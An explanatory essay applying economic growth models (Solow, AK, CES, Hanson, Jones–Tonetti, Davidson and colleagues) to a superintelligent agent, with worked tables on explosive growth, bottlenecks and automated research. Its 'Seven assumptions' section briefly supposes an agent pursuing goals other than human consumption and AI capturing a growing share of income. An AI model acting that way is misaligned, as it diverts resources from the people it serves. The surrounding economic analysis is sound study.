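# Economic growth models and a superintelligent agent able to rebuild planets and galaxies

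## What growth models assume and what a superintelligent agent would change

Growth economics studies how and why an economy's output rises over time. Its main tools are growth models, small sets of equations that describe how workers, machines and knowledge combine to produce goods, and how people use some of those goods to make more machines or knowledge. Economists built the standard models to explain growth in industrial countries over the past two centuries. Some have since applied the same equations to artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most or all human work. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed that literature and found that such AI typically speeds up growth and lowers wages' share of income.

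A superintelligent agent able to take planets apart and rebuild them is a far more extreme case than the ones these economists had in mind. Only parts of their theory apply to it.

### Output, capital, labour and technology

Output is everything an economy produces in a year. Economists usually measure a country's output by gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of all final goods and services, and the planet's by gross world product. Capital means the things people have made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, roads and computers. Labour is human work. Technology, as economists use the word, is whatever allows the same capital and labour to produce more, including better ways to run a warehouse as well as better engines.

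A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of these inputs. The most common one carries the names of the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, who proposed it in 1928:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α (alpha), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. If α is one third, 10% more machines with the same workforce yield about 3% more output. The model assumes that doubling both machines and workers doubles output, because a second identical factory with identical staff should produce as much as the first.

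Economists estimate α from capital's share of income. When firms compete, each machine and each worker earns roughly the extra output it adds, because a rival firm would outbid anyone who paid less. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, capital's share of income then equals α. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2016) puts that share for American business at an average of 34.2% between 1948 and 2000, rising to 38.7% by 2012. Economists therefore customarily set α at one third.

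Describing a whole economy with one formula is a drastic simplification. Jones concedes that the formula holds exactly only under very strict conditions, which nobody believes are met. Economists still use it because they have learned a good deal by interpreting data with it.

### The Solow model, with numbers

Robert Solow's 1956 model adds one rule to the production function. People save a fixed fraction of output and turn it into new machines, while a fixed fraction of existing machines wears out each year. The yearly change in K is therefore sY − δK, where s is the saving rate and δ (delta) is the rate of wear.

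The example economy has a fixed workforce, α of one third, and A equal to 3. Its people save 30% of output, and 10% of machines wear out every year. All quantities below are per worker, and one unit of output makes one machine.

| Machines | Output | Gain from one more machine | New machines built | Machines worn out | Output growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 22% |
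| 8 | 6 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 27 | 9 | 0.11 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0% |
| 64 | 12 | 0.06 | 3.6 | 6.4 | −1.5% |

With one machine per worker, an extra machine raises output a lot, and the economy builds nine machines for every one that wears out. With eight per worker, output has doubled, but wear has risen eightfold because it grows in proportion to the number of machines, while output grows more slowly. With 27, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. An economy that started with 64 would shrink towards 27.

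The cause is diminishing returns. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) explains that if machines are added while the number of workers stays the same, workers eventually have as many machines as they can handle.

Saving more would not keep this economy growing. If its people saved 60% of output instead of 30%, output per worker would rise from 9 to about 12.7 and then stop. If they saved everything, it would stop at about 16.4. So even an owner with no wish to consume could not double output per worker by accumulating machines.

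A rise in A works differently. Suppose technology doubles, from 3 to 6. Output per worker jumps at once from 9 to 18, the larger output pays for more machines, and the economy settles at about 25.5. Technology therefore gets a second effect through the machines it makes worthwhile, and steady growth in A gives steady growth in output per worker for as long as A keeps growing. American data fit this reading. Jones reports that output per hour in private business grew 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. More capital relative to output accounted for 0.1 percentage points of that and a more skilled workforce for 0.3, which leaves 2.0 points for technology. (Strictly, the 2.0 points are whatever the other two items fail to explain, and one early researcher called the residual a "measure of our ignorance".)

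The Cobb-Douglas formula is also a lenient case because it sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, at exactly 1. Enough machines could then raise output without limit, and only wear prevents this. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that put the real elasticity between labour and capital below 1. In that case, a scarce input holds back output however plentiful the others are, and with a fixed workforce and fixed technology, output approaches a limit that adding machines cannot raise. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person must still decide what to compute.

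### Where technology comes from

Solow's model assumes a growth rate for A without explaining it. Paul Romer's 1990 work explained that growth by treating technology as a stock of ideas that researchers produce. His central observation was that ideas are nonrival. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use one spreadsheet program. Doubling workers and machines already doubles output, so doubling the ideas as well must more than double it.

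Charles Jones argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that people discover ideas and each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, so incomes keep rising only while the number of researchers keeps rising. In the very long run, this requires a growing population.

All these theories have to fit the steady growth of American GDP per person, which rose at close to 2% a year from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), with the Great Depression as the one large interruption. According to Jones, the rate held up because research effort grew about fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. He attributes only about a fifth of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to longer schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a growing share of people in research. These last three cannot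 keep rising forever, so Jones thinks the growth rate could fall markedly.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and polynomial growth

Arguments about advanced AI and growth often depend on whether growth is exponential, hyperbolic or polynomial. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same, at about 35 years for 2% growth and about 23 years for 3%. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In polynomial growth, the quantity follows a fixed power of time, such as its square or cube, so it keeps getting larger but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

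All three growth paths in the table start at size 1 and grow at first at a rate of 3% a year. After t years, the size is e^(0.03t) for exponential growth, 1/(1 − 0.03t) for hyperbolic growth and (1 + 0.01t)³ for polynomial growth. The figures in brackets are the yearly growth rates at that moment.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Polynomial (cubic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
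| 10 | 1.35 (3%) | 1.43 (4.3%) | 1.33 (2.7%) |
| 20 | 1.82 (3%) | 2.5 (7.5%) | 1.73 (2.5%) |
| 30 | 2.46 (3%) | 10 (30%) | 2.20 (2.3%) |
| 33 | 2.69 (3%) | 100 (300%) | 2.35 (2.3%) |
| 100 | 20 (3%) | none: infinite at year 33.3 | 8 (1.5%) |
| 300 | 8,100 (3%) | none | 64 (0.75%) |

For the first decade, an observer with ordinary statistics would struggle to tell the curves apart. After that, each doubling in the hyperbolic column takes half as long as the one before. No real economy becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula can describe at most a limited period of history, after which some factor it leaves out determines growth.

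Economic growth may already have gone through a long period of acceleration. Davidson notes that world output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A hyperbolic curve fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE quite well and, when extended, reaches infinity by 2047. He explains the acceleration as a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. The older data are shaky, and Davidson gives the recent steady trend more weight for the near future. Still, the long record is evidence against assuming that growth must stay at 2%.

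Economists use "explosive growth" in two senses. From here on it means growth of world output of 30% a year or more, which doubles output in under three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. It uses the earlier peak so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. The threshold is about ten times the present rate. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

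By contrast, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, uses "explosive" for growth whose rate keeps rising, whatever its level. An economy that grew at a constant 40% a year would pass the 30% test but would not be explosive in this sense. The hyperbolic economy in the table has a rising growth rate from the start, but that rate stays below 30% for the first thirty years.

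### The agent, and what "unlimited engineering" includes

A superintelligent agent is a system, or a group of copies acting as one, that far exceeds humans at every kind of thinking and can direct machines to do all physical work. Unlimited engineering means that the agent can work out how to build any device that the laws of physics permit.

The agent would not be omnipotent, because energy, matter, time and the speed of light would still limit it. It could design a power station as efficient as thermodynamics allows, but no more efficient. It could design machines to dismantle Mercury, but lifting the rock against Mercury's gravity would take the same minimum energy regardless of who designed them. An order sent from Earth to Neptune would take about four hours to arrive.

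In the Solow model, an agent with unlimited engineering ability would make technology jump to the highest level physics permits, where it would stop improving. In the example above, with a fixed human workforce, a thousandfold rise in A would eventually raise output per worker about 32,000-fold, after which growth would be zero. Continued growth has to come from changes the agent makes to the structure of the model, specifically to what counts as an input and what limits its supply.

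### Seven assumptions

Growth models first assume that nobody can manufacture labour. Davidson examined papers that project world output to 2100 and found that they all take the size of the workforce from outside the model, often from United Nations forecasts. Machines are an accumulable input, meaning that output can be used to make more of them, but workers have not been one since the birth rate fell. *Explosive Growth from AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily be scaled up as the economy grows. Full automation, when machines can do every task in production and research, removes that limit and therefore the reason growth stopped at 27 machines.

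Growth models also assume that ideas come from people. Jones's link between growth and population depends on this assumption and fails once machines do research. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automated research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself.

Natural resources hardly appear in growth models. Y = A K^α L^(1−α) has no term for land, ore or energy. Price trends in the twentieth century partly excuse the omission. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the real price of a basket of coal, iron ore and four metals fell by a factor of five between 1900 and 2000 while demand for them soared, though the price rose steeply afterwards. Epoch AI judges that world energy use could still expand a thousandfold. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would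 reach that limit in about 26 years.

The standard production function also leaves out geography. It assumes that every worker can use every machine and that a new idea reaches everyone at once, which is false even within one country. Jones cites an estimate by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti that places like Silicon Valley and New York would have four to eight times as many people if land-use rules did not keep workers out. An agent with factories around several stars could wait decades for one factory to answer a question from another.

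In standard growth models, people save now so that people can consume later, and output is valuable because humans consume it. A superintelligent agent might have a goal other than human consumption. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future without policy intervention in which growth accelerates, but AI itself captures a growing share of income and the benefits of growth no longer go to humans.

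The models also assume that many owners trade at market prices. The argument that workers and machines earn what they add to output depends on rival firms bidding for them. A single planner that controlled all resources would have no rivals to bid against. The production function could still describe what the planner's factories produce, but α would no longer show how that output is divided.

The last assumption is that output can be summed in money. GDP adds steel to haircuts by weighting each by its price. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth therefore assumes that statistical agencies measure output, including new kinds of product, at least as well as those in today's rich countries do. If one agent owns everything and sells nothing, there are no market prices to use as weights, and it is unclear what would have to grow by 30% for growth to count as explosive.

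## When machines can replace all labour

Under full automation, an owner who wants more labour can get it by building robots, or computers with suitable software. The shortage of workers that ended growth in the Solow example then disappears.

### The AK model

Take the Solow production function, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), with α at one third, and suppose that a machine and a robot worker each cost one unit of output. An owner who wants the most output from a given budget spends a third of it on machines and two thirds on robots. (At any other split, one more unit of the neglected input would add more than one unit less of the other would take away.) Both inputs then rise in step with the budget. The formula already assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output, so output is now proportional to everything the owner has built. Let K stand for that total, robots included, and the production function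 shrinks to

Y = AK

Economists call this the AK model. A now means the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Each year the economy adds sAK of new capital and loses δK to wear, so capital and output both grow at the rate

g = sA − δ

The size of the economy doesn't appear in this expression, so growth does not slow as the economy gets bigger.

Suppose yearly output equals one third of capital, people save 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 8.3% − 5% = 3.3% a year, about the current rate for the world economy. On these figures, replacing every worker would not speed up growth, although growth would no longer need new ideas or a rising population. If the owner reinvests everything, growth becomes 33.3% − 5% = 28.3%, just short of the 30% that counts as explosive. Saving everything therefore makes growth permanently more than eight times as fast,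 whereas in the Solow example it could not keep growth going.

Machines that can do every job will sustain growth only if they are also cheap relative to what they produce. In the Solow economy of the previous section, with A at 3, a savings rate of 30% and depreciation of 10%, robots that cost one unit each would produce growth of about 38% a year. If each robot cost more than about ten units, roughly what one human worker produces in a year, savings could not keep up with the wear on robots and machines, and growth would stop as before.

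Continued technological progress would raise A. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), show that the growth rate then climbs without limit, though it stays finite at every date. If saving is 25%, wear is 5%, and A starts at one third and rises 2% a year, output would grow 5.3% in the first year and more than 30% a year after about seventy years. An agent with unlimited engineering ability would instead raise A quickly to the limit set by physics, after which output would grow at a high but constant rate.

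An economy can reach AK-style growth while humans still work. Trammell and Korinek consider the case in which AI permanently raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Labour is still useful, but production no longer requires it. As capital accumulates, output approaches AK and its growth rate approaches sA (they ignore depreciation), even with a constant population and no new technology.

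### Two estimates of how fast such an economy would grow

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), an early quantitative model, starts from a Cobb-Douglas economy with human labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Computer prices halve every two years. Machines that could replace a person are at first too expensive for anyone to buy. Once their price falls far enough, investors start to build them, and the number of machine workers grows as fast as demand requires.

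He chose deliberately cautious exponents: 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Human population grows 1.5% a year and general technology 1%. His formula for steady growth, in words, adds up the growth that comes from outside the model, each source weighted by its exponent, and divides the total by one minus the exponents of everything people can accumulate:

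- Before machine intelligence: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3% a year
- After machine intelligence: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45% a year

Computer prices fall at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year. Once machines replace all labour, computers take on labour's exponent of 0.25, so a quarter of the economy's inputs get cheaper at that rate. World output would then double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

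Almost all of the 45% comes from falling computer prices. Without them, growth in the second line drops back to about 4.3%. Without the 1% for general technology as well, growth is zero, because the exponents sum to 0.77 and accumulation alone runs into diminishing returns. An agent that had already found the best computer that physics allows would be in this position. Hanson's model therefore describes growth well while machines are still improving, but poorly afterwards.

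The model is also sensitive to small changes in its parameters. In one variation, Hanson lets technology improve with production experience. Reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. He set this version aside to stay cautious.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the opposite simplification in one of their three arguments for explosive growth. They drop technological progress, keep constant returns, and ask how cheap a digital worker must be. With an exponent of 0.7 on labour and figures for the American capital stock and workforce, growth exceeds 30% a year if

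cost per digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

For the left-hand side, they take a published estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. They divide a year's worth of operations by the number a dollar of hardware buys, which gives about $15,000. A saving rate of 20%, ordinary for a rich country, is then enough. An owner who saved everything could pay ten times as much per worker and still reach 30%.

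Their answer is much higher than the 3.3% above because it implies a larger A. Growth of 30% with 20% saving requires yearly output of about 1.5 times the capital stock, where the earlier example assumed one third. A $15,000 machine that does the work of an average American pays for itself very quickly. But the $15,000 covers only the computing and electricity for a mind that runs as efficiently as a brain, not the arms, wheels and power supply that physical labour needs. The software would be no obstacle for a superintelligent agent, so the growth rate would probably depend on the cost of the bodies.

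Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate, partly because it relies on using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has checked them.

### If returns to capital fall slightly

The AK model needs an exponent on capital of exactly 1. Samuel Hammond centred his reply to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu on this requirement, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). If the exponent is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth fades, while an exponent slightly above 1 makes growth hyperbolic. In his view, a forecast that depends on an exponent of exactly 1 is a consequence of that assumption and is weak evidence about the world.

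He is right mathematically, but whether it matters depends on how quickly growth fades. With Y = A K^α, capital grows at a rate of sA K^(α−1) before depreciation. If α is 0.95, each doubling of capital multiplies that rate by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a drop of about 3.4% (from 33.3% to 32.2%, for example). After ten doublings, when the economy has about a thousand times as much capital, the rate is still 71% of its original level.

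The next table gives the growth rate of capital after wear, for an owner who reinvests everything, with the same starting values as before.

| α | At the start | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings | Growth stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% | never |
| 0.95 | 28.3% | 18.6% | 11.7% | 55 doublings |
| 0.8 | 28.3% | 3.3% | none | 14 doublings |
| 1/3 | 28.3% | none | none | 4 doublings |

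With an exponent of 0.95 rather than 1, the thousandfold expansion takes about 34 years instead of 28, a difference that would matter little to people living through it. The objection is serious at 0.8, and even at 0.95 for an economy that saves little. With 25% saving, growth after wear falls from 3.3% to 0.9% over ten doublings, because wear stays at 5% while gross growth shrinks towards it.

An exact copy of a factory should match the original's output, so an exponent below 1 must come from something the owner did not double, such as ore of the same quality, a site as good as the first, or cooling water. For an agent that can build anything, the exponent summarises how scarce such things are, and it may change during the expansion.

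Erdil and Besiroglu also defend their view on the grounds that research adds to output. When they include an estimate of its contribution, growth is hyperbolic for any exponent on capital above 0.68. Hammond doubts that this contribution would hold steady, and expects it to shrink towards zero without a major breakthrough. For the agent considered here, Hammond's argument is stronger, because once the agent has reached the limits of technology, research adds nothing more to output and growth depends on capital alone.

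### When one input holds back the rest

So far, every input could eventually stand in for every other, at least to some degree. Most economists who expect only moderate growth from AI reject this assumption. They use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on capital and labour it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L). Hold labour at 1 and add capital:

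| Capital | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| infinite | 2 | 0% |

With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, an infinite amount of one input only doubles output if the other stays fixed. This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. It is 1.35 times the starting output at σ = 0.3, 8 times at 0.75 and 512 times at 0.9, and there is no ceiling at σ = 1.

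In the last column, the abundant input becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, and nearly all income goes to the scarce one. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Prices fall in sectors where productivity rises quickly, such as farming, and those sectors shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors such as live entertainment become more expensive and take up a larger share. Growth in the whole economy is then limited by the slow sectors, because the fast ones have become a small part of it.

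Aghion and his co-authors built this into a model of automation. Output requires many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. In their example, growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about one third even as the proportion of automated tasks approaches 100%. This happens because people move into ever fewer tasks, which remain essential and expensive. The economy becomes an AK economy only if machines take over the last task or automation runs fast enough relative to investment.

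### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine how much this matters in practice in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft whose numbers they warn may change. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Studies usually estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, those estimates are upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because automation makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other. They also note that computing power grew enormously after 2000, yet the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as expected when the elasticity is below 1.

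Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Suppose instead that AI did half of the work humans do now, which accounts for a third of the economy, and did it with infinite productivity. GDP would rise by a little under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75.

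To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. From 1950 to 2023, American private business raised its productivity by 1.2% a year, beyond what extra workers and machines contributed. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Even with these better machines, 87% of that productivity growth would have vanished if firms had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines did in 1950.

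Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward in two versions. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

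The measurement depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. No statistics exist on what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each period. If automation were actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. The February abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution posted in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points, while the March draft gives 3 across all the industries studied. By July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner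 than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

That disagreement is about the path to full automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. Both camps can accept what follows once no task needs a human. In Jones and Tonetti's model, production then equals capital multiplied by its productivity, which is the AK model again, and growth accelerates for as long as machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti forecast slow change because the last few tasks take decades to automate, but a superintelligent agent has by definition already automated those tasks.

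### Nordhaus's tests

If the world were approaching such a point gradually, statistics should show signs of it beforehand. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; published in a journal in 2021). By a singularity he meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth driven by information technology, which he argued depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. He proposed several tests of whether the acceleration was near and concluded that it was not.

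*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts six tests and reads the result as "not before 2100". One test is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and in Nordhaus's data it was slowing down. Another is whether capital's share of income is rising towards 100%, since a fully automated economy would pay nothing for human labour.

Newer data on the second test lean slightly the other way. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share in American private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 100% in the second half of the next century, so the trend is little sign that machines will soon replace all labour. But capital's share may be a poor warning sign. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks but never reaches zero, growth accelerates for decades while capital's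 share stays near 36%. All such tests also assume that machines take over gradually enough for the change to show up in the statistics. They could give little warning of an agent that became able to do everything within a few years.

### Bottlenecks that remain when no task is too hard

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated house, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal, and playing professional sport. A superintelligent agent can rewire a house, since that work is merely difficult. Professional sport is different because spectators pay to watch humans, so a robot that plays better is not a substitute.

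Hanson allowed for jobs that only humans can do, because people may attach status to being served by a real human. If this work keeps an exponent of 0.05, growth in his model falls from 45% to about 31% a year, and output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Growth falls only modestly because his Cobb-Douglas formula sets the elasticity of substitution at 1. Under CES with an elasticity of 0.5, if human-only services made up 5% of the economy and could not expand, growth in everything else could raise total output at most twentyfold.

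Even this ceiling does not apply to the stock of machines. Jones and Tonetti combine all tasks in a single production function, so in their model a shortage of kindergarten teachers also slows the construction of power stations. In reality, making solar panels does not require kindergarten teachers. If machines can do every task involved in making machines, the machine-building part of the economy can grow at sA − δ, however slowly human services expand. Tasks that only humans can do limit human consumption and measured GDP, but they limit an agent only if it wants those services or if people who control something it needs insist on them.

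Waiting is harder to avoid, because extra machines don't make concrete cure or crops grow faster. Hanson's model omits such delays by assuming that new capital is ready for use at once. Erdil and Besiroglu report that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. The reduction is larger in the AK example. If a new machine starts work two years after the spending on it, the growth rate solves g = sA e^(−2g) − δ, and with everything reinvested it falls from 28% to about 18%. A ten-year delay would lower it to about 9%. Growth continues despite the delays because the agent can have any number of projects under way at once.

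Greater intelligence helps least with bottlenecks in physical inputs. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations made modest gains in efficiency and can make few more, because thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat any engine can turn into work. They conclude that growth could stall even after full automation and even with a superintelligence, if an essential input cannot improve much. But an agent can get more energy by building more power stations of the same kind. Until sites, metal or sunlight become scarce, it can accumulate energy capacity as readily as anything else, and the exponent on capital stays near 1.

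## When research is automated

An AK economy grows at a constant rate only while A stays the same, and research raises A. When machines do the research, better technology also gives their owner more researchers, so growth could speed up without outside help. Growth speeds up this way only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The ideas equation

Let S be the level of some technology, such as the speed of a chip, and keep research effort fixed for now. Economists often write the yearly improvement as

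dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). As technology improves, this rate falls if β is above 0, stays constant if β is 0, and rises if β is below 0.

To solve the equation, multiply both sides by βS^(β−1). The left side is then the rate of change of S^β and the right side is just β, so S^β goes up by β every year. Starting from S = 1,

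S = (1 + βt)^(1/β)

When β is −1, the formula is 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 1. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches the exponential e^t. When β is one third, it is a cubic. The growth paths in the first section's table are these cases, with time rescaled so that growth starts at 3% a year.

In practice β is positive. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is roughly 15% more researchers each time, or a β of 0.2 (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For the economy as a whole, a common estimate of β is 3.1, which means that technology that is twice as good needs 8.6 times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of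 Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that studies of AI algorithms also find that ideas alone do not produce acceleration.

Automation changes the result because research effort no longer stays fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models the supply of AI researchers as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. If machines do all software research, the equation gains a factor of S and becomes dS/dt = S^(2−β), so growth accelerates whenever β is below 1. If they do only a fraction f of the tasks, and the tasks combine as in a Cobb-Douglas formula, the extra factor is S^f and growth accelerates if f is greater than β.

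(This is strictly an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord points out that AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, so the equation gives something like a lower bound. On the other side, twice as many researchers may make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work.)

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The equation shows that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. If β for software were 2, fully automated research would improve software by the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth rate would fall toward zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), an early attempt to treat Good's claim as an economic question, examined the returns from using intelligence to improve intelligence. Yudkowsky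 expected large returns, partly because a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But he didn't specify the return curves, and proposed that each side of the debate write down its own so that historical evidence could refute some of them.

### The condition for accelerating growth

The software loop is one of several. Better chips also increase the supply of AI labour, and higher output pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues combined such loops in a model where progress in one field helps research in others. Reduced to its essentials, their condition for a growth rate that keeps rising is

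f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + 1.5 × f_A/β_A + f_Y > 1

Each f is the fraction of tasks that machines do in software research (S), hardware research (H), general research (A) or ordinary production (Y).

To see where the terms come from, suppose the supply of machine labour rises by 1%:

- Effort in software research rises by f_S per cent. Software then improves by f_S/β_S per cent before the greater difficulty of new ideas uses up the extra effort.
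- Chips improve by f_H/β_H per cent for the same reason.
- General technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent. As in the Solow model, this raises output both directly and through the extra machines it pays for. With a capital exponent of one third, the total effect is 1.5 times the direct one.
- Machines that work in production raise output by a further f_Y per cent.

Chip purchases rise in proportion to output, so everything on the list adds to the supply of machine labour. If these additions total more than the original 1%, each round is bigger than the last.

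Davidson and colleagues set β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research.

| What machines do | Sum of the terms |
|---|---|
| 20% of hardware research | 1.00 |
| 16.7% of software and hardware research | 1.00 |
| 13.4% of everything | 1.00 |
| All software research | 1.00 |
| All general research | 0.48 |
| All production, no research | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.32 |
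| Everything | 7.48 |

The top three rows are the thresholds that the paper rounds to 20%, 17% and 13%. The row for production alone is the AK model, in which growth is steady and does not accelerate. General research alone falls well short, as Trammell and Korinek would expect.

The thresholds are low almost entirely because of chips. Hardware's β is 0.2, a figure that comes from half a century of unusually productive research, and dividing by it multiplies the effect of each automated hardware task by five. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a β of 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%, and the hardware loop could sustain itself alone only if all hardware research were automated.

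Growth may not feel explosive after an economy crosses the threshold, either. If an economy now growing at 3% a year were barely past the threshold, with dS/dt proportional to S^1.02, it would take about 1,700 years to reach infinity.

Growth is much faster in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. They calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress and assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Within six years it reaches a singularity, the point where the formula gives infinite output. Full automation of software research only brings the sum to 1, so all the acceleration comes from the 5% automation elsewhere, mostly through the hardware term. The forecast therefore depends on software research needing no people and on chips continuing to improve as readily as they have so far.

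### Bottlenecks in research

The fractions in the condition are constant only under a Cobb-Douglas formula. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, the percentage gain from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of spending. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, that share falls as the input becomes abundant. Machine labour could then have less influence on the pace of research as it became plentiful, and the sum could drop back below 1. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks at least as quickly as the shares of the old ones fall.

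*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how quickly AI might take over tasks by learning each one from the data generated when the economy performs it. With a fixed stock of capital, the fraction of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it had taken to reach 10%. When capital can accumulate, growth in the model becomes infinite at a finite date even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because data never wears out and helps both to automate new tasks and to improve old ones.

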